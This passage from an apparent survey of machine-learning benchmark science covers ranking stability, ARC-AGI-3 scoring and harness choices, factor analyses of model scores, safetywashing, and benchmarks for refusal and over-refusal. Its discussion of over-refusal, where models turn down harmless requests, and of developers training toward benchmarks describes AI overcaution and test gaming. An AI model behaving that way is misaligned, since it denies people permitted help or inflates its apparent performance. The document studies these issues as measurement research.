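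## The view that stable rankings and predictions are enough

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026), Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, bases a general account of benchmarks on the idea that people can use a score without agreeing on what it measures. He argues that the main scientific product of a benchmark is a ranking of models, not a measurement of each one. On this view, a benchmark succeeds if it orders models correctly and the order holds elsewhere, whatever the scores measure.

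### Why a ranking might be enough

Machine learning researchers may train a model any way they like, but they then compare all the models on the same test set. Hardt calls this an iron rule. Freiesleben and Zezulka observe that the case for a new algorithm depends largely on whether it beats the best previous score.

Statisticians would keep the test data locked away, because researchers who keep checking their scores can adapt their models to the test cases. Machine learning researchers instead put the data online and competed on it for years. Hardt discusses this in an essay that shares the book's title, published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He accepts the usual complaints that benchmarks encourage gaming and transfer poorly to the real world, but still thinks they must have worked in some sense, because the progress was real.

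His explanation is that model rankings replicate across datasets even though accuracies do not. Models rank in much the same order on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. For a more demanding test, researchers used ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that matches ImageNet only in size. They trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, and the ranking was the same.

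Label errors can change models' scores without changing their ranking. Suppose 10% of the labels in a yes-or-no test are wrong at random. A model with true accuracy a then has a measured accuracy of 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a), or 0.1 + 0.8a. Models with true accuracies of 95% and 85% score 86% and 78%, so both scores are too low, but the better model still ranks first. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, concludes that with unreliable annotators it is best to collect only one label per item. The argument is weaker if the errors aren't random, because a model that confuses the same dog breeds as the annotators gets an advantage over one that doesn't.

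### The re-created test sets

Much of the evidence for stable rankings comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, in which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) re-created the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new images from the same larger collection as the originals, and two graduate students followed the original labelling instructions. For ImageNet, they gathered 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr in roughly the same period as the originals and paid online workers to check the labels.

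Models lost accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 too, between 3 and 15 percentage points, but the ranks barely moved on either test set:

| Test set | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 27 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
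| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Sampling error of about 1 point either way cannot explain such losses. The better models lost less. Each extra point of original accuracy corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet one. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest candidate images, the models almost exactly matched their original ImageNet accuracies, so absolute accuracy depended heavily on how strictly the images had been filtered.

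The new images were harder for networks but apparently not for people. According to *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, the best human labeller scored above 99% on the object classes of both sets, while the best network fell from 95% to 89%. So the gap between networks and people also depends on the test set.

The order was less stable at the top, where NASNet rose from fourth place to first. That is unsurprising, because only 0.4 points had separated it from the leader. Hardt notes that the number of test cases needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many. Even a good benchmark can therefore rank only models whose scores are far enough apart.

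### When models arrive differently prepared

The ImageNet models were mostly trained on the same images. Language models are trained on different and often secret collections of text, so one may have trained heavily on a task that another has hardly seen. Hardt compares them to students taking an exam, where a weaker student may have crammed harder.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured how closely 24 benchmarks agreed in ranking 61 models. They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs on average, if there were no ties. Benchmarks on the same subject agreed only slightly more, with an average of 0.55 among mathematics tests.

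Their remedy is to give all models the same preparation. They trained each model on the benchmark's own training questions, kept the version that did best on separate validation questions, and then tested it. With 61 models and 24 benchmarks, this required 1,464 trained models. The average τ rose to 0.76, or agreement on about 88% of model pairs, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For mathematics, τ rose to 0.84.

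The new ranking, however, orders models by their potential, meaning how well they do after training for the task. A company that plans to adapt a model needs this ranking, but somebody who will use a chatbot without adapting it needs to know how it performs now. The experiment also covered only models with at most 14 billion parameters and benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples. Better agreement doesn't prove that the order is right, because training can also remove differences that users care about.

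Combining many benchmarks into one ranking is another source of instability. Suppose we rank models by their average place across three tasks. Model A beats model B on the first two tasks and loses to B on the third, so A wins with places 1, 1 and 2 against B's 2, 2 and 1. Now add two weak models that come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A's places become 1, 1 and 4 while B's stay the same, so B now ranks above A. Hardt argues that this sensitivity to irrelevant changes necessarily grows with the diversity of the tasks, so the stability of the ImageNet years doesn't extend to such combined rankings.

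### Whether the order holds where it matters

A ranking of models can hold across similar benchmarks and still fail on the tasks people care about. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested 23 models on four popular commonsense knowledge benchmarks, repaired versions of all four, and eight other tasks that require unstated background knowledge. Most of the repaired versions ranked the models much as the originals did, so the originals had little wrong with them if judged only by whether their rankings were stable.

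Gevers and Daelemans then tested whether adding commonsense scores to model size and scores on three unrelated benchmarks improved predictions of performance on the eight tasks. They fitted the predictions on five model families and applied them to the sixth. The commonsense scores helped most consistently with two tasks, one about characters' false beliefs and one about the physical consequences of actions, but helped little with sarcasm detection. The repaired benchmarks predicted no better than the originals. Some tasks had very few items, 31 in one case, so the failures may partly reflect noise. Still, even if commonsense benchmarks rank models in the same order, that is not enough to establish that the order holds for commonsense tasks in general.

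Rankings may also be least stable where people need them most. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compares how often 13 models' outputs count as unsafe under different evaluation conditions. Gemma-2-IT was always among the three safest. The models in the middle changed rank the most, especially those that developers had trained further for a particular domain. Many buyers have to choose between models in the middle, and they need a benchmark for this more than for recognising the extremes.

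### Predicting scores from a common scale

A more ambitious version of the view requires a benchmark to predict new scores as well as rankings. Researchers arrange known scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then look for a few underlying dimensions that reproduce most of the table. Ruan and colleagues did this in 2024 and used the dimensions to predict results on more complex tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that a single dimension explained 70% of the variance in their table, and 86% after all models had received the same task training. In both cases, the dimension correlated with the amount of computing power used to train the models. Someone who only wants predictions can use such a dimension whether or not it is an ability.

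Epoch AI's joint scale, which Ho and colleagues introduced in 2025, places models and benchmarks on one line. It resembles the Rasch model, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. If a model scores 73% on a benchmark with D = 0 and α = 1, its estimated capability is 1. If a harder benchmark has the same α and an estimated D of 3, based on other models' results, the model's predicted score there is 12%. Epoch AI can therefore compare models that never took the same tests. It publishes the capability estimates as an index for following progress after older benchmarks become too easy.

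If each model has a single capability and every benchmark has a positive α, the formula implies that all benchmarks rank the models in the same order, apart from noise. An average τ of 0.52 fits this prediction poorly, at least for models that were not equally prepared. A scale with several dimensions could allow for models' different strengths, provided the extra dimensions improve predictions for new scores. The zero point is arbitrary, as in the Rasch model, so twice the index does not mean twice the capability.

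### A perfect order and a wrong decision

Suppose a regulator allows a model on the market only if it refuses at least 90% of dangerous requests. Experts could establish the true rate with a slow and costly evaluation, but the regulator uses a cheap automatic test. The figures here are invented:

| Model | Expert evaluation | Cheap test | Correct decision | Decision by cheap test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
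| A | 60% | 85% | Fail | Fail |
| B | 72% | 89% | Fail | Fail |
| C | 81% | 92% | Fail | Pass |
| D | 88% | 95% | Fail | Pass |
| E | 96% | 98% | Pass | Pass |

Both evaluations rank the models in the same order, so the Spearman correlation is 1, but the cheap test passes two models that should fail. Its scores are 12.4 points too high on average. Subtracting 12.4 from each doesn't solve the problem, because E then gets 85.6% and fails as well. The cheap test's scores are also less spread out, with a standard deviation 0.36 times that of the expert evaluation.

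Since the cheap test ranks the models perfectly, some cutoff on it must give the right decisions. Here, any cutoff above 95% and up to 98% works. But the regulator can't find such a cutoff from the cheap test's scores alone. Someone has to run the expert evaluation on at least a few models, preferably including some close to the limit.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EVALBUILDER*, measure order and level separately for this reason. They gave five AI agents 16 hours each to build cheap substitutes for two expensive benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks). The agents saw the reference scores of seven models, and the researchers then tested the substitutes on those seven and three others. *Bias* is the average difference between substitute and reference scores, and *spread* is the ratio of their standard deviations.

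Six of the ten substitutes had a spread below 0.5, meaning they compressed the differences between models by more than half. The substitute from Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest Spearman correlation, 0.59, but it shrank the differences to about a quarter of their size and overstated scores by 22 percentage points on average. None of the ten kept the models in the correct order either.

Scores can also be nearly correct but useless for ranking if the models' true scores are close together. DeepSeek-V4-Flash built a substitute for SWE-bench Verified whose scores were off by only 3 points on average, the smallest error of all. Yet the substitute ordered just 43% of model pairs correctly, while guessing would get about half right.

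DeepSeek-V4-Pro built another substitute for SWE-bench Verified. This substitute ordered 70% of pairs correctly among the seven models DeepSeek-V4-Pro had seen, but only 14% of pairs that included a new model. These percentages are rough because they come from only ten models, but they are a reason to check a substitute's ordering on models its builder never saw.

### Which decisions need a level

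The required evidence depends on the decision:

| Decision | What the scores must get right |
|---|---|
| Whether a new training method improves a model | The order of the old and new versions |
| Which of several models to adapt for a task | Their order after adaptation |
| Whether a better model justifies a higher price | The size of the difference |
| Whether a model meets a safety limit | The level, especially near the limit |

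Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, compares the first kind of use to a compass and the last to a certificate. He thinks defenders and critics of benchmarks often talk past each other because defenders have the compass in mind while critics are thinking of the certificate. Interviews by Hardy and colleagues in 2025 fit this description. Academics considered public benchmarks suitable for tracking research progress, while people working on products and policy often found them inadequate for substantive decisions.

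The two uses also differ in whom a mistake harms. A research team that follows a misleading ranking may waste a training run, but can usually recover. When an unsafe model passes a threshold, the harm falls on users who had no part in the test. A company that distrusts a score can run a pilot before committing. Koyejo points out that regulators have less room to experiment, and that developers will optimise against whatever threshold a rule contains.

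## How far protocol details decide the score: the ARC-AGI series

Whether a model passes a threshold or beats a rival can depend on details of the protocol that the ideal criterion does not specify. The ARC-AGI tests show this unusually clearly. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created them, began with a formal definition of intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, publishes its scoring rules, any changes to those rules, and scores for the same model under different test conditions.

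### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough training data or hand-written rules. He defined intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, meaning how well a system learns unfamiliar tasks relative to what it already knew and what it saw while learning. In simplified form:

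intelligence = average over tasks of [weight × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

The full formula also multiplies by the level of skill required and averages over the different courses of training that could lead to it. The three main terms are all measured against the length of the shortest program that solves the task:

- *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of that program one would still have to add to the simplest program that does best on the training examples.
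- *Priors* are the share that the system already contains before training.
- *Experience* is the useful new information that the system receives during training. If it fails to take something in, the same information counts again next time.

Suppose the shortest solution is 100 bits long and the generalisation difficulty is 0.6. A learner that starts with 50 of the bits and learns the other 50 from one lesson scores 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.6. A slower learner that needs the same lesson four times scores 0.6 / (0.5 + 2) = 0.24.

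Nobody can compute any of these terms exactly, because each depends on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of a shortest program. In practice, nobody knows the shortest program for playing chess well, or how much of it a language model has already learned from chess books. Chollet also left the choice of tasks and weights to the evaluator.

His first test, ARC-AGI-1, therefore tries to hold the terms steady instead of measuring them. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Everyone sees the same few examples, which limits experience. The rules draw only on *core knowledge*, such as objects and basic geometry, which limits differences in priors. Every task is new, so a memorised answer should not help. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept this format but made the rules harder, so people need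 about 300 seconds per task instead of 30.

### From the definition to a count of actions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and has at most five keys, an undo and a click. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes what stands in for each term:

| Term in the definition | Stand-in | What the stand-in misses |
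|---|---|---|
| Priors | Games use only core knowledge, with no words, numbers or familiar symbols | Other knowledge that happens to help |
| Generalisation difficulty | Each game must differ from known video games and from the other games | How close a game is to a model's training data |
| Experience | Actions the player takes to finish each level | Practice on similar games before the test |

The novelty check is a rough, practical version of Chollet's idea. The designers consider two games too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solution programs joined together. They can detect a similarity only if somebody manages to write the shorter program.

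To score an agent, ARC Prize compares its actions on each level with a human baseline:

level score = (baseline actions / agent's actions)², with an upper limit

game score = sum of (level number × level score) / sum of all level numbers

An unfinished level scores 0, and the final result is the average over all games. Here is a five-level game with a baseline of 10 actions per level, for an agent that finishes only four levels:

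| Level | Actions | Level score | Level number × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Not finished | 0 | 0 |

The agent gets 4.75 out of 15, or about 31.7%. Without squaring, it would get 40%. With squaring but equal weights for all levels, it would get 46%, and a rule that only counted finished levels would give it 80%.

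These choices can also change which agent wins. Suppose a second agent finishes all five levels in 20 actions each. It gets 25% under the official rule and loses to the first agent, but without squaring it gets 50% and wins. ARC Prize squares the ratio because it thinks half credit is too generous for taking twice as many actions as a person, and that squaring separates near-human play from much worse play. That preference is reasonable, but Chollet's definition doesn't determine which agent is more intelligent, so a different preference would be just as faithful to it.

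To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent that uses five times the baseline number of actions on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, since such a slow agent would earn at most 4% for that level. But the levels come in a fixed order, so an agent that is stopped on level 2 cannot attempt levels 3 to 5, which carry 80% of the weight in a five-level game. The effect is negligible only if agents that are this slow on one level would rarely do well on later ones.

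ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* does not count reasoning steps or tool calls as actions, so an agent that thinks about each move for an hour scores the same as one that plays the same moves instantly. The designers knowingly left out time and computation, and chose to count actions partly because they can count them the same way for people and machines. The leaderboard shows the cost of each run, but cost does not affect the score.

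### The human baseline

The baseline comes from tests on members of the public in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants, while the *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports 486. Participants received about $130 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they finished, and had one attempt at each game. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it finished it.

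This is what ARC Prize means when it says that people can solve 100% of the games; it does not mean that a typical person can. In the published counts for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) reached the end. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. Only six of the games had player success rates above 50%, although the designers made the public games easier than the private ones.

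momom2, a user of the forum LessWrong, objects that the designers chose a metric that guarantees high human scores and heavily penalises anything below them. "Close to binary" is too strong a description of a rule that gives 25% for taking twice as many actions. But the contrast that ARC Prize drew at launch, between 100% for people and less than 1% for AI, does compare two different things. One is the share of games that at least two people can finish, and the other is an efficiency score. OpenAI later estimated from the gameplay records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the harder semi-private games, so there was still a very large gap.

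ARC Prize originally used the second-best player on each level as the baseline. On 14 April 2026, it switched to the median player among those who finished the level, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*. Suppose ten people finish a level in 10, 12, 14, 15, 17, 20, 22, 25, 30 and 40 actions. The old baseline is 12 actions, and the new one is 20 because ARC Prize uses the slower of the two middle players. An agent that needs 24 actions would now score 69% on the level instead of 25% for the same play.

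ARC Prize made this change to reduce the effect of luck. In at least one level, an early choice that a player had to make blindly could rule out the shortest solution, and a baseline set by an unusually fast player penalized an unlucky choice too heavily. ARC Prize also raised the limit on a level score from 100% to 115%, because a player who beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one still scored below 100% overall. According to ARC Prize, the two changes together shifted scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI. The effect could be much larger for an agent that plays at nearly human pace, but no leading model did so in April.

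The new limit is also ambiguous. The formula printed in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper limits the ratio to 1.15 and then squares it, which allows a level score of up to 132%. According to the paper's text, however, a level can score at most 115%. ARC Prize's current documentation matches the text, squaring the ratio before applying the limit. An agent that finishes the first four levels in 8 actions each and the fifth in 20, against the usual baseline of 10, scores 75% under the original limit, 85% under the documented rule and 96.5% under the printed formula.

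Since the limit rose, an AI can score 100% without matching the median player on every level, because extra credit on some levels can make up for a shortfall on others. For example, an agent that takes 9 actions on each of the first four levels and 11 on the fifth gets 100%. ARC Prize's statement that 100% means an AI matched or beat the median player on every level is therefore no longer strictly true.

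### Practice before the test

Counting actions measures only an agent's experience during the game. A model may also have practised on thousands of similar tasks beforehand, and the ARC Prize team believes this happened with the two earlier tests.

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose slowly for years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks, and the best competition entry in 2024 reached 53.5%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3-preview scored over 75%, according to the news site The Decoder. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose faster. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%, at $0.20 per task. A year later, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

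Keeping the test tasks secret does not prevent developers from training models on similar ones. A developer can have a model invent and solve tasks in the same style, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of such tasks, the secret ones may not be very new to the model. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives one piece of evidence that models have trained on ARC material. ARC tasks represent colours by numbers, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the numbers to the correct colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

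This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC data, which is unsurprising because the public tasks have been online since 2019, but much weaker evidence that practice inflated the score. To show that, the designers would need new, equally hard tasks in a different style, on which a model that had relied on practice should do clearly worse. In Chollet's terms, heavy practice adds experience that the score doesn't account for and makes the test tasks less novel. It is also an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less informative once people aim for it.

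The designers responded by making the private games of ARC-AGI-3 differ from the public ones in their mechanics as well as their details. They also chose to base official scores on runs without a special *harness*, the software around a model that controls its inputs, memory and available actions, because they worried that scores obtained with a harness built for ARC games would measure the intelligence of the people who built it.

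Researchers built harnesses using three public games, then tested them on games they had not seen. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but it scored 0% on another game with or without the harness. This is a strong argument against harnesses tailored to particular games, but a weaker one against general features such as a better memory.

### The same model with a better memory

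OpenAI raised exactly this issue in July 2026. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the official test. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI blamed two features of the official harness:

- It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes that went with them, but not the thinking behind them.
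- It deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, that is room for about 40 grids.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with *compaction*, in which the model continues from a summary of the earlier conversation. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. The higher score doesn't show whether OpenAI's model was better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which held the official record at the time with 30.2%, because OpenAI used the easier public games and a different harness. The Decoder was among those who compared the two scores.

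ARC Prize then began to publish two sets of results. Its standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward the notes that the model chooses to keep. The *provider adapter* uses the developer's own methods for preserving reasoning and compacting long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported these results for the semi-private games in September 2026, with costs here rounded to the nearest $100:

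| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The harness also changes how much reasoning effort affects the score. In the standard harness, raising effort from medium to maximum adds 24 points. With the adapter, raising effort makes no real difference, and Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none". One plausible explanation is that a model without its earlier reasoning has to work the game out again before every move, and more effort helps it do so.

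Constantin also points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness. On the same harness as Sol, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

The scores would look different if they accounted for cost. If the $18,800 for the 99.9% result covers one pass through the 55 semi-private games, Astra cost about $340 per game. Human testers tried about nine games per session, so each human attempt cost roughly $15 plus any bonus.

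ARC Prize released its results for the year on 4 December 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, the gap between the two harnesses persisted in newer models:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The adapter figure for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's general list of results, which doesn't name the harness, but a score so far above 81.2% presumably used the adapter. If so, the choice of harness affects both the scores and which model comes first, because Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points in the standard harness and trails by 2 with the adapters.

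The same results cover a competition for systems that run offline on limited hardware. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25% on the private tasks, and three other teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, and nobody claimed its grand prize. Entrants build their whole systems for these tasks, so their scores reflect benchmark-specific engineering, which the official leaderboard tries to exclude.

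### Which harness is closer to the ideal

ARC Prize originally argued for a minimal harness on the grounds that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need outside help designed for a particular kind of task. A common interface also makes it easier to attribute score differences to the models. Provider adapters differ between companies, and the evaluator cannot check what a model carried from one move to the next because the reasoning the adapters preserve is hidden.

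OpenAI replies that it uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in its coding agent Codex, and trains its models to work with them, so they are not specific to ARC. A harness that discards the reasoning therefore tests a system that hardly anyone uses. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper comes close to conceding this. It proposes to test models as developers offer them for general use, allows tools behind that interface, and predicts that the best general ideas from harness research will end up behind it too.

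A common interface can still favor some models over others. If the harness deletes private reasoning, a model that keeps its plans there loses much more than one that writes them into its visible replies. The difference in their scores then partly reflects how their developers trained them to take notes. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem with language models that had been prepared differently for a benchmark.

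Note-taking can work well when the harness supports it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition system built on an open model. Its agents record confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files that remain available when the conversation grows too long. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games. It includes many other improvements, so the score does not show how much the files contributed.

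For Chollet's ideal, the adapter seems better. He wanted to know how efficiently a system learns compared with a person, and the people who set the baseline remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next. A general memory also contains no information about the games, so it adds little to priors in his sense. This argument would fail if a developer tuned its adapter to ARC games. The standard harness measures something narrower, how well a model can learn when it has to leave notes for itself. ARC Prize now similarly says in its testing policy that the two harnesses measure different things, and it labels their results separately.

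### An experiment that could decide

The disagreement is partly about whether the standard harness gives models a handicap that the human testers didn't have. Evaluators could test this by having people play in relays, with a new player taking over every few moves and seeing only the recent grids, the list of past moves and the previous players' notes. If relay teams did about as well as ordinary testers, a model's low score in the standard harness would reflect poor note-taking. If their scores fell sharply too, it would be unfair to compare models' scores in that harness with the existing human baseline, and a model at 62.7% might already be well above people playing under the same conditions.

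A second experiment would separate the features that the adapters combine. Evaluators would run many models on the same unseen games, with private reasoning kept or discarded and old messages summarised or deleted, while holding reasoning effort and budget fixed. They could also instruct the models in the standard harness to write down every hypothesis. If that instruction closed most of the gap, the models could already learn the games but didn't record what they needed without being told. *Reasoning Is More Than the Model* describes AlphaDiana, a system for such controlled comparisons across models and harnesses, on tasks that include mathematics and coding.

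Neither experiment shows which score better predicts learning outside ARC. To find out, evaluators would need to count how many actions each model takes to become competent at new tasks of a different kind, such as learning an unfamiliar program or board game. They should not use either of the two harnesses for these tasks because, as Campbell and Fiske warned, one score can predict another well just because both were measured the same way. A third harness could give every model a complete, searchable record of what it has seen and done. Alexis Fox and colleagues won first place in the competition's paper track with this kind of approach.

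This last experiment would need to include weaker models. Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all score between 97.5% and 100% with their adapters, and scores that vary so little can predict almost nothing. Their scores with the standard harness range from 49.8% to 81.2%, but this doesn't necessarily make the standard harness more informative, because the extra spread could come from differences in note-taking rather than in learning.

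## Whether patterns of scores reveal what a benchmark measures

Nobody can tell from ARC-AGI-3 scores alone whether a gap between two models comes from learning or from note-taking. Comparing scores across many benchmarks may reveal more. If reasoning tests in different formats rank models similarly, and knowledge tests rank them differently, the reasoning tests probably measure something distinct enough to name separately. Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix uses this logic, and researchers now have scores for enough language models to try it.

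### One dimension behind most scores

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, so sharing a category raises the correlation only modestly.

Factor studies look for the few latent traits that could produce such correlations. Burnell and Hao (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they named reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that their statistical model fitted the data worse than social scientists usually accept, which Burnell and Hao had expected with so few language models. Kearns also describes a 2024 study of 591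 models by Ilić and Gignac, who tried to sort benchmarks into the abilities of the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory but could not get an acceptable fit. They settled on a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance, plus one narrower factor. This is early evidence against Freiesleben's proposal to borrow the human network, although nobody designed those benchmarks with the theory in mind.

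Newer data look similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, also found strong positive correlations between scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* accounts for general capability and names the main remaining pattern for Claude, Anthropic's family of models. If the name fits, part of the remaining variation reflects how one developer trains its models.

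When one dimension accounts for most of the variation in models' scores, a benchmark meant to measure something else may largely measure that dimension. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested safety benchmarks for this problem. They standardised the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks and computed the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models. It captured 71% of the variance, and they used it as a capability score. MT-Bench, a conversation test that they classed as an alignment benchmark, correlated 0.79 with this score. The capability benchmarks correlated 0.68 with one another on average, so MT-Bench behaved like another capability benchmark. A developer could therefore train a larger model and present its higher MT-Bench score as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing. Ren and colleagues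 add that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a safety benchmark good. Scores from coin flips would also have a correlation of about zero.

### Fifty-six benchmarks and eleven concepts

Desai and colleagues asked more broadly whether benchmarks described as measuring the same thing agree with each other. Campbell and Fiske's method works best with a validated test to compare against, and AI has few if any, so Desai and colleagues compared whole groups of benchmarks. They gave each of 56 benchmarks one of eleven labels, based on its developers' description. Four labels were for capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation) and seven were for safety, including bias, privacy and refusal of harmful requests.

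They ran 53 models on all of these and then dropped eight benchmarks. On four, the best model scored barely higher than the median one. On the other four, the answer format had distorted the ranking. On one of these, bAbI, models were told to answer in a single word, although the answer to 52 of its 1,000 questions was a route such as "west north". 47 of the 53 models got all 52 wrong.

For the remaining 48, Desai and colleagues computed rank correlations within and between labels. They also made a finer comparison on the 37 benchmarks whose answers are scored only as right or wrong. For each pair of these benchmarks, they fitted the Rasch model twice, once with a single trait per language model and once with a separate trait for each benchmark. They hid 20% of the answers and compared how well the two versions predicted them, using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer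 gets a higher predicted chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, a second trait should barely improve the predictions.

| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from a second trait |
|---|---|
| Knowledge and knowledge | 0.002 |
| Over-refusal and over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 0.011 |
| Reasoning and reasoning | 0.016 |
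| Refusal and refusal | 0.021 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

Two reasoning benchmarks differ from each other slightly more than a reasoning benchmark differs from a knowledge benchmark. The rank correlations also fit this pattern. If summarisation is excluded, capability benchmarks with the same label correlate no more strongly than those with different labels.

This doesn't prove that reasoning and knowledge are one ability. Suppose general ability produces 70% of the variance in every score, and the specific ability being tested, reasoning or knowledge, produces 5%. Two reasoning tests then correlate at 0.75, and a reasoning test and a knowledge test at 0.70. With 53 models, the standard error of each correlation is about 0.07, so a real difference this small is easy to miss. Desai and colleagues did not remove the general dimension before comparing the labels, and they suggest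 doing so in future work.

The average correlation between safety benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 lower than between capability benchmarks with the same label, and many pairs labelled refusal, safety detection or bias had correlations near or below zero. Using a second trait gained an average of 0.032 within safety labels and 0.012 within capability labels. The difference in correlations was larger among models released since October 2024 than among older ones (0.38 against 0.21), so weak older models did not cause it.

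Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks showed the clearest separation. A refusal benchmark rewards a model for turning down harmful requests, and an over-refusal benchmark penalises it for turning down harmless ones. The two sets of scores correlated at −0.42. The gain of 0.062 is hard to interpret, because a Rasch model with one trait cannot represent a trait that raises one score and lowers the other. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores of privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks for that reason before comparing them with capability benchmarks, but mention no reversal for this pair. A single tendency to refuse could account for much of the gain, but probably not all of it, since −0.42 is far from −1 and leaves room for models that tell harmful requests from harmless ones unusually well. A buyer needs both scores whether or not a single tendency explains the gain.

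### The effect of a shared format

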